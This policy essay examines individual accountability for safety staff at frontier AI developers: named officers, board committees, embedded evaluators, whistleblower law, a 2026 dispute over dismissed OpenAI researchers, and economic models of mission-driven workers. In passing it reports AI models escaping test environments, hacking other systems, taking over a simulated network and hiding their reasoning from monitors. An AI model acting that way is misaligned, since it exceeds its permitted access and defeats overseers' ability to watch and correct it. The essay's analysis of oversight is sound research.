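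Corporate liability seems right for compensation and should remain the main remedy for victims, but that does not rule out holding individuals accountable too. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators punish the bank and then consider one executive's responsibility as a separate, narrower question. This meets most of the objections above, because the regime assigns the duty beforehand to someone with the authority and pay to match, and it rarely targets junior staff. The strongest remaining objection is that an ambitious executive might accept the risk and just document their decisions more carefully.

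### Responsible officers and board committees

Frontier developers already have some named roles for safety decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared their safety frameworks in late 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed with a model, and the decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations that the company's leadership could reject, and a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. Google DeepMind relied on several internal councils. Meta referred to a "leadership team" without saying who was on it, and xAI assigned particular risks to "risk owners" but identified no oversight body.

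Anthropic's officer came closest to a British senior manager, because the framework gave one identifiable person defined duties. But the officer both ran the safety policy and helped decide whether a model met it, and the rules for data protection officers discourage that combination. OpenAI separated advice from decisions more clearly, but its advisory group mainly judged whether safeguards were good enough for deployment, and the July breach happened earlier, during testing.

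OpenAI's committee structure may have some legal force. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta can therefore ask what the committee knew, a kind of accountability most developers do not face.

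The EU's code of practice requires more of its signatories. They must assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company, task at least one member of management with supporting and monitoring risk management, and have a board committee or independent body oversee it. As written, these requirements resemble the British map of responsibilities, but they include neither a regulator's approval of each manager nor personal penalties.

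### The White House Accord and Illinois SB 315

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. The document specifically covers preventing models from hacking other systems. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

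The internal team and the board committee are the parts of the accord most useful to safety staff. If the test environment fails, a team with a recognised duty to check it would have a reason to tell the directors, who could not easily dismiss the problem as someone else's responsibility. But the accord does not name an officer or set a penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". A company that ignored its own board committee would be breaking a promise, but no signatory could sue it for doing so.

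Illinois's SB 315 uses audits to hold frontier developers accountable. These audits can compare what a company promised with what it did, and an auditor would probably have asked what happened after the alert on 27 June. But auditors usually arrive months later and report on the company as a whole. Audits would make an individual answerable only if the company had already recorded who was responsible for each control, so they would work better alongside a responsibilities map. Auditors would also depend on the records and staff that the company let them see.

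### Embedded evaluators

Some evaluators want to work inside the company while a model is being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument fits what happened in May and June.

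Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic has gone further so far. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a less convincing choice because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group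 with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors' access is much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that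 it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

The restrictions on conversation matter because an assessor should hear from people such as an on-call employee with doubts about a test, who may not be on a list that managers drew up. An assessor who could read the incident log would also know how many escapes had taken place. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 escapes when it told investigators about more than 80.

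Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors altogether. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is also too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This goes too far if it means that METR's access is worthless, because METR can still publish what it finds, and a company that expelled it would have to explain why. But the point about authority is correct. A bank supervisor can rely on a regulator's legal powers, while an embedded evaluator who disagreed with the decision on 27 June could only have argued with the on-call staff and, if the contract allowed it, told the public afterwards.

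## Refusing, dissenting and reporting danger

An employee who refuses to remove an inconvenient test result from a system card, or to run a test they consider unsafe, may change nothing, because the manager can give the task to a colleague. The good a refusal does depends largely on how easily the employer can find someone else, but the employee faces the consequences either way.

### The replaceable employee

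Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe the developer's position as a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals refrain because doing so would harm them too much. In their model, society wants ethical AI, and the company wants to make a profit and survive in its market. The developer's first priority is to keep the job, and the second, as a member of society, is to see AI developed ethically. In their example, a developer notices that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting it might make the product perform worse. Managers may ignore the developer's complaint or threaten to replace the developer.

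Companies face a similar dilemma, since a company that slows down for ethical reasons may lose to a competitor that does not. Strümke and colleagues think that solving the employees' problem would also solve the companies' problem, because a company cannot do unethical work if nobody will do it. They therefore want AI development to become a single licensed profession, modelled on medicine. Anyone who built medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence, and national bodies would keep registers and maintain the code. If a developer refused to do unethical work, the employer would know that any replacement had to follow the same code. A developer who agreed to do the work could lose their licence.

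The value of refusing a task can depend heavily on whether someone else would do it instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee loses 1 unit by refusing, that the task would cause 10 units of harm, and that refusal prevents the harm only if nobody else does the task. If the chance of replacement is 95 per cent, the expected benefit of refusing is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 units, which is less than the employee's loss. At 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 5 units. On these numbers, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance of replacement is below 90 per cent.

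Safety staff often worry about much larger harms, but they rarely know that these will happen. A harm of 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance of occurring has an expected harm of 10, as before, so its size alone does not necessarily justify refusing when replacement is nearly certain.

The sum also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. At 50 per cent, strangers gain 5 and the employee still loses 1, so someone with rent to pay may reasonably do the task. A code that makes replacement harder raises the benefit of refusing, while legal protection, severance pay or a hardship fund reduces the employee's loss. An employee may need both kinds of help.

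### Whether a code would make replacement harder

Strümke and colleagues expect the chance of replacement in a licensed profession to be "very small", although they acknowledge that professional codes may have less effect than they believe. Suppose a manager can ask five colleagues in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is only 33 per cent, so the expected benefit of the first refusal is 3.3. With ten colleagues it falls to 1.1, which makes refusing barely worthwhile. If each colleague has only a 50 per cent chance of refusing, five colleagues bring it down to 0.3. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because people find it easier to refuse when they know others have. Even so, a code has to persuade nearly everyone to refuse, or the law has to limit whom the manager can ask.

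The American Medical Association has long forbidden doctors to take part in executions, but US states have carried them out anyway, using technicians or doctors who kept their names secret. But in 2006, a federal judge required medical professionals to take part in California's planned execution of Michael Morales. Two anaesthetists withdrew hours before it was due, the state could not find a replacement, and California has not executed anyone since. Later lawsuits and politics prolonged the halt, but the refusal initially worked because the court had reserved the task for people with a medical qualification.

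Codes are weaker across borders. A company with offices in several countries could move a task to one where its staff need no licence. Strümke and colleagues point out that medicine's international declarations do not depend on national legislation, but a shared text gives no one the power to enforce it abroad. Foreign rivals may also do what a domestic company's staff refuse to do. In her interview with Gosier, Sharma said the United States would not slow down unless its competitors also agreed to, since comparably powerful models were coming out of China.

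This objection applies to some refusals much more than others. If an engineer refuses to build a dangerous capability, a competitor may build it within months. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took on the work. But if an evaluator refuses to sign a misleading system card, no foreign company can publish that card instead. Much of what safety staff might refuse to do is similar to signing that card, so a national code could still be useful.

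As AI agents take over more of the research at frontier developers, a manager could respond to a refusal by assigning the disputed test to a model bound only by the developer's rules. A professional code for people would not prevent this unless a law or contract reserved the task for them.

### Dissent without resignation

Sharma told Gosier that she expects professional standards to let engineers dissent without having to resign. Medicine, her main model, does not always work this way. In the 1970s Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, objected to developing a children's medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin, which she feared might cause cancer. The company took her off the project. She resigned and sued, citing the Hippocratic oath.

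Pierce lost in the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1980. The court accepted that a professional code can protect an employee from dismissal, but only if it expresses a clear mandate of public policy. The court found the oath too general to forbid the research. Six years later New Jersey passed a statute that protects some employees who refuse to take part in unlawful or dangerous activities.

Sharma's claim is therefore correct only with some additions. Professional standing gives dissenters an argument that managers may respect, but whether they keep their jobs usually depends on a statute or a contract. A specific duty, such as including a material test result in a safety report, is also more likely to persuade a court than a promise to serve humanity.

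### From "Right to Warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can also make dissent less risky by acting together. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

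That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks and to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

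The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" had far more signatories. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which she put the number of signatories at 1,386, including herself, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees.

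A company can easily dismiss 13 people, but it could hardly dismiss 1,386 without damaging its own work. Yet the signatories asked the American government to set the pace and did not threaten to refuse anything. Government pacing would address the companies' dilemma directly instead of waiting for employees to solve it. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September, but the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the public by then, so the letter's influence is hard to judge. A joint letter also does little to protect a signatory whom the company later accuses of something else.

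### From objection to public disclosure

An employee who sees a danger would normally raise it first with the person who gave the instruction. That person may know something the employee does not, and a private objection carries little risk. The objection should be in writing, so that nobody can later deny having received it. This step has a weakness, because the manager who gave the instruction also judges the objection.

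The employee can then go to a senior executive, a board committee or an anonymous reporting channel. Directors can overrule a manager. Someone who reports anonymously is often easy to identify, though, because perhaps only three people in the company have seen the test result.

Refusing a task while staying in the job keeps the employee's name off work they consider wrong and lets them notice the next problem. Refusal is most effective when the task needs a rare skill or a particular person's signature. If the danger remains, the employee can report it to a public authority, which, unlike colleagues, can demand documents and impose penalties. But the authority may lack the expertise to understand the report, and the employee's legal protection depends on details such as whom they told. Kodama and Chen therefore suggest consulting a lawyer before reporting, and note that many whistleblowing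 lawyers offer free consultations.

Resigning ends an employee's part in the work and can lend weight to a warning, because it requires a sacrifice. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, lawmakers took notice. But resigning also removes a critic from the company and ends that person's access to the evidence.

Publishing confidential information should be a last resort. It may be the only way to warn people when every authority has failed, but nobody can undo it, and the information reaches rivals and attackers as well as the public.

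The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test for this last step. Under it, employees may go public if the harm is serious and they have tried first their superior and then every internal channel. They are obliged to go public only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that disclosure will prevent the harm. But trying every internal channel can take months, and a developer can go from a worrying test to a release in days. In an emergency, safety staff should be able to go straight to a regulator.

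### How other professions limit confidentiality

Lawyers, doctors and engineers all owe confidentiality to a client, patient or employer, with exceptions for danger. The table gives the main American rules, with the National Society of Professional Engineers' code as the example for engineers.

| | May disclose | Must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | To prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | The same, in a few states such as Illinois |
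| Doctors | To avert a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public | Certain infections and suspected child abuse; in many states, therapists must act to protect a patient's likely victim |
| Engineers | With consent, or where the law or the code allows it | To an appropriate authority, if someone overrules them and life or property is in danger |
| AI safety staff | To the recipients that whistleblower law protects | No professional duty |

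Engineers have the strictest professional duty to report danger. In a 1989 case, the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had promised to keep a report on an apartment building confidential. The owner told the engineer that the building's electrical and mechanical systems broke safety rules. The engineer warned the owner and mentioned the conversation in the report, but did not tell the authorities. The board decided that failing to tell them was unethical because tenants were living in the building.

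Who receives a report matters as much as the danger it describes. In *W v Egdell* (1990), an English court approved of a psychiatrist who had sent a confidential report on a dangerous patient to the hospital and the government. The trial judge had said that selling the report to a newspaper would have been unlawful. Safety staff could adopt a similar rule. An evaluator might have good grounds to show a regulator how a model's design hides its reasoning, but publishing the design could help other companies copy it.

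The therapists' duty usually concerns a victim the therapist can identify. An evaluator who finds that a model can help with biological weapons has no particular victim to warn, so the engineers' duty, which does not depend on an identifiable victim, fits better.

### What the law protects now

In California, SB 53 gives special protection to employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing catastrophic risk. Most of the developers' safety staff in the state should qualify, but employees of outside evaluators do not. According to Kodama and Chen, protected employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a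 catastrophic risk.

Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This is high enough that an evaluator who has seen a model take over a simulated network in 3 of 20 attempts could not be sure the risk meets it.

A broader California rule protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. SB 53 makes this rule more useful by forbidding misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a manager removed an important result from a system card, the writer could report the omission to the state as a possible violation. Neither list of protected recipients includes outside evaluators, journalists or the public.

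Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give risk staff an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, they must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going. An employee using this channel needs only a good-faith belief in the danger, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The channel meets part of the request in "Right to Warn", but the company still runs it.

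A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. A model's design is usually a trade secret, but a dangerous design may break no law, so the statute may not protect staff who report it.

Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law would also gain enforceable protection through the Whistleblowing Directive from August 2026. The directive lets people go to an authority without telling their employer first. It also protects those who go public if the authority fails to take appropriate action in time, normally three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. An employer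 that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another good reason. Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute are in Britain, where a separate 1998 law covers warnings that someone's health or safety is in danger.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or failures to respond to substantial dangers, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), so the danger itself need not be illegal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and could get their jobs back and receive double back pay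 if their employer retaliated.

Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest of the federal proposals, partly because its threshold of a "substantial and specific" danger is much lower than SB 53's. They point out that the same wording has protected government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered a nearly identical version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

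Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. One sponsor's office has said that California's frontier safety law would be among those overridden. The original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on Californian staff depends on which parts Congress passes.

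### What companies promise

Company policies can offer more than the law requires. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had made public about whistleblowing. Only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it also ran a reporting hotline. Meta had a hotline and referred to its policy in its code of conduct. Alphabet's general code covered staff at its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and Anthropic had made a voluntary commitment in its safety framework. xAI had not published a policy but had answered all the institute's questions. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had disclosed nothing.

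This comparison measures openness, which is useful to someone choosing an employer, but not how a company treats people who report concerns. In January 2026, OpenAI, which had the most open policy, dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy who is right. A general reporting policy may also leave out how employees can talk to outside evaluators, which was the question that mattered most at OpenAI later that year.

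### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account.

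All three wanted to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some companies were discussing designs that would write out less of it. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for developers to agree not to use such designs. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact.

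On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak and suspected Greenblatt. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

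OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement to NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, it said that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

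The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had needed access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

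Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. The timing gives some support to the researchers' suspicions, since all three had criticised OpenAI's direction and two had worked on an embarrassing investigation. But safety staff can also mishandle secrets, and an employer that suspects a leak has good reason to investigate the people in contact with the suspect. The disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that would have proved a leak or cleared the researchers. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice, but an approved channel that keeps a record would better protect an employee working with an outside evaluator.

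Mowshowitz thought most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. Mowshowitz allowed that OpenAI might have good reasons that it could not legally or ethically disclose. Balesni partly hoped for an innocent explanation, such as a badly run investigation by people who had slept too little that summer.

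On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership, urging it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise concerns.

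Anthropic's agreement with METR shows what a clearer rule might look like. Under it, employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors restrict contact with employees more tightly.

### What a professional tribunal could have examined

An independent professional tribunal could have begun by separating the three cases, which OpenAI announced together. It could have compared the proposal Balesni sent to Greenblatt with the internal draft, and asked whoever authorised the conversation what limits they had set. It could have checked whether anyone had told Korbak which channels to use with METR. It could probably have answered most of the questions about Wang from the access logs, her request to remove the access and her report of the mistake.

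The tribunal would then have had to consider motive. It could have found out who ordered the dismissals, whether those people had been in dispute with the researchers, and what happened to other employees who used Signal or opened the wrong email. If colleagues with no record of dissent had received only a warning for the same conduct, OpenAI's explanation would have looked much weaker. The tribunal's members could have promised secrecy, examined the model designs in private and left them out of the published reasons. This might have benefited OpenAI too, since it could have proved a serious breach without revealing the secret.

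American hospitals already do something similar. Before a hospital withdraws a doctor's right to treat patients there, it normally gives the doctor written reasons and a hearing. A 1986 federal law encourages this by shielding the reviewers from damages if they follow a fair procedure. The hearing panel may still favour the hospital.

A court could examine OpenAI's motive as well. Under California law, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But conversations with METR or Greenblatt were not reports to a protected recipient. The researchers' warnings to their own managers might qualify, if a court accepted that no longer being able to see a model's reasoning is a specific and substantial danger. A professional tribunal could ask whether each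 researcher had behaved as a careful safety researcher should, because it would not be limited to protected reports.

A tribunal set up by a voluntary association could not force OpenAI to produce its logs or reinstate a dismissed employee. Frontier developers would have to accept the tribunal's authority in their employment contracts. For example, they could agree to give written reasons whenever they dismiss safety staff, show the tribunal the relevant records, and pay compensation if it rules against them.

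## What a sense of mission does to safety work

More than a thousand people signed "Pacing the Frontier", although no professional rule required it. Many people take jobs in AI safety because they want advanced AI to turn out well for humanity, and some accept lower pay or risk their careers to do so. This mission motivation is a willingness to do more for an organisation's purpose than pay alone would bring about. It can make people more diligent than a contract could, but it can also tie them to an employer whose conduct they are supposed to check.

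### Mission and duty

A sense of mission commits a person to a purpose, or to an employer who seems to serve it, whereas professional duty commits them to a role and its rules. A prison doctor has a duty to treat prisoners properly whether or not the doctor believes in prisons, and has the same duty to the prisoners at the next prison after changing jobs.

Mission and duty usually lead to the same conduct. They conflict when breaking a professional rule seems to serve the mission. Suppose an evaluator joined a developer because she thinks it is more careful than its rivals. A week before a launch, she finds that the new model gives useful help with a nerve agent when a request is phrased a certain way. If she puts this in the system card, the launch will slip by two months, and a rival with weaker safeguards will win the customers whose money pays for the next model. To serve the mission,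 she might leave the result out and have the fault fixed quietly after the launch, but her duty to the card's readers is to report it.

If the rival is more dangerous and the delay would put it ahead, her silence might prevent more harm than it causes. But she is badly placed to judge either point, because she knows far more about her own company's tests than about the rival's, and most of her colleagues joined for the same reason she did. An evaluator at the rival could use the same argument to justify staying silent.

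Her silence would also make other people's honest reports less useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators find a serious fault in 20 models out of every 100. If they always report it, a clean system card, meaning one that lists no serious fault, shows that they found none. If they hide half the faults, readers will see 90 clean cards, 10 of them false, and won't be able to tell which. Readers would then have to assume an 11 per cent chance of a hidden fault behind every clean card, including those from evaluators who have never hidden anything.

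### A model of motivated workers

Besley and Ghatak (2004) studied how a mission affects effort and pay in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, published in the American Economic Review in 2005. They had in mind workers such as doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, is the probability of success. The worker's disutility from effort is *e*²/2, so each increase in effort is harder than the last. The employer cannot observe effort and can only pay a fixed wage, plus a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds.

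Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, who cares about the mission. If the employer pays a bonus *b* for success, the worker gains *b* + θ from it and chooses the effort *e* that maximises *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2, which is *e* = *b* + θ. Knowing this, the employer chooses the bonus that maximises (π − *b*)(*b* + θ), which is *b* = (π − θ)/2. The worker's effort is then (π + θ)/2.

If π = 0.8, a worker with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The employer pays the motivated worker half as much for each success and gets 50 per cent more successes.

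This result holds only if the worker has too little money to pay a penalty for failure and has poor alternatives, and if success is worth at least as much to the employer as to the worker. If θ is larger than π, the employer pays no bonus and relies entirely on the worker's commitment. Besley and Ghatak also assumed that π and θ add up to less than 1. The example breaks that assumption, but this doesn't matter because effort still stays below 1.

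The condition on alternatives matters most for AI safety, since a good machine-learning researcher at a frontier developer can usually get another well-paid job. When outside offers are good enough, they determine how much the employer has to pay, and the bonus becomes √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ, where *u* is what the worker could get elsewhere and *w* is the fixed wage. Effort is then √(2(*u* − *w*)) and doesn't depend on the worker's motivation. The table shows both situations, using *u* − *w* = 0.245 for the outside offer. The last column is the employer's expected gain before it pays the fixed wage.

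| Worker | θ | Bonus | Effort | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated, poor alternatives | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Unmotivated, poor alternatives | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Motivated, good outside offer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Unmotivated, good outside offer | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

When a motivated worker and an unmotivated one both have good outside offers, they work equally hard, but the employer can pay the motivated one less. So a developer that recruits sought-after researchers through its mission may be saving money more than it is gaining effort. This assumes that a bonus can produce as much effort as commitment does, which is doubtful for work that managers find hard to judge.

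### When the employer changes its mission

In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It removed that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors continued.

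Kaplan's reason is close to the one that tempted the evaluator to stay silent. The same mission, ensuring a careful company is at the frontier, can support a promise to pause and later support withdrawing it. But Anthropic published the change and added regular risk reports, so outsiders could judge the decision, whereas the evaluator's readers would not have known there was a decision to judge if the evaluator had stayed silent.

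In Besley and Ghatak's model, when a contract cannot fix the mission, the employer chooses the mission it likes best after hiring the worker. A safety pledge that a company can rewrite is much like this. Suppose the pledge was the main reason an employee joined, and removing it reduces θ, the employee's motivation from the mission, from 0.4 to 0.1. At the old bonus of 0.2, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the company raises the bonus to 0.35, effort recovers only to 0.45, so the company pays more for each success and gets fewer of them than before. The employee may also leave for an employer whose mission is closer to their own, such as a government institute.

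These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has published a measure of how Anthropic's staff reacted. Some may have always thought the pledge naive and worked harder afterwards. Still, Besley and Ghatak found that matching workers to a mission raises productivity but also makes an organisation conservative, because changing course becomes more expensive. That expense protects the public when the proposed change is a weaker safety promise, though it was not enough to stop Anthropic from weakening its pledge in February 2026.

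Safety staff could make it more expensive for a developer to abandon its safety commitments. If a contract can specify the mission, an employer may find it worthwhile to move the mission closer to what staff want in order to attract and motivate them. A researcher with several offers could ask for a clause that lets them leave with all their shares, including unvested ones, if the company withdraws a named safety commitment. If only a few researchers had such clauses, withdrawing the commitment would cost the developer little, but if several hundred did, its directors would have a good reason to reconsider.

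### When success means stopping a launch

In the model, the employer and the worker both want the project to succeed. That describes an engineer building a better classifier, but not an evaluator whose best work may be finding a reason not to launch.

Suppose success means discovering such a reason, and that the delay costs the company 0.3. This case lies outside Besley and Ghatak's model, which assumes that success is always worth something to the employer, but the same arithmetic shows the problem. The company would like to charge the evaluator for succeeding, but it can't, so it pays no bonus. An evaluator with θ = 0.4 still works at 0.4 out of commitment, and the company loses 0.12 on average, whereas it would lose nothing with an unmotivated evaluator. An employer that considers only the launch therefore does worse the more the evaluator cares, and it can respond by hiring someone who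 cares less or by giving the evaluator less time and access.

Developers don't always think this way. A fault that evaluators find before launch usually costs the company less than one that customers find afterwards, so the company may welcome the discovery. The conflict is sharpest over dangers that would harm strangers, appear years later or never be traced to the model. The public most needs evaluators for these dangers, and a mission shared on paper gives little assurance about them.

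### Careers, talent and commitment

If commitment matters so much, employers might worry that good pay and prospects will attract the wrong people. The best test of this comes from rural Zambia, where the government was creating a new job for community health workers. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, built an experiment into the recruitment drive. In a randomly chosen half of the drive's 48 districts, the posters emphasised service to the community, and in the other half, career advancement. Everyone hired did the same job on the same terms, so any difference in performance came from who had applied and been chosen.

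The career posters did attract less prosocial applicants on average, but the difference came only from the less talented applicants, whom the selection panels mostly rejected. The recruits who had seen the career posters were more talented than the other recruits and just as prosocial. They made 29 per cent more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 per cent relative to areas where recruits had seen the other posters. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, vaccinations and births in health facilities also rose.

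Erika Deserranno found the opposite in a similar experiment in Uganda, published in 2019, in which she varied what applicants expected to earn as health promoters. Applicants took higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated people stayed away. Recruits with that motivation also stayed longer in the job and performed better. The results may differ partly because the Zambian selection panels could choose from a large pool and had ways to recognise talent.

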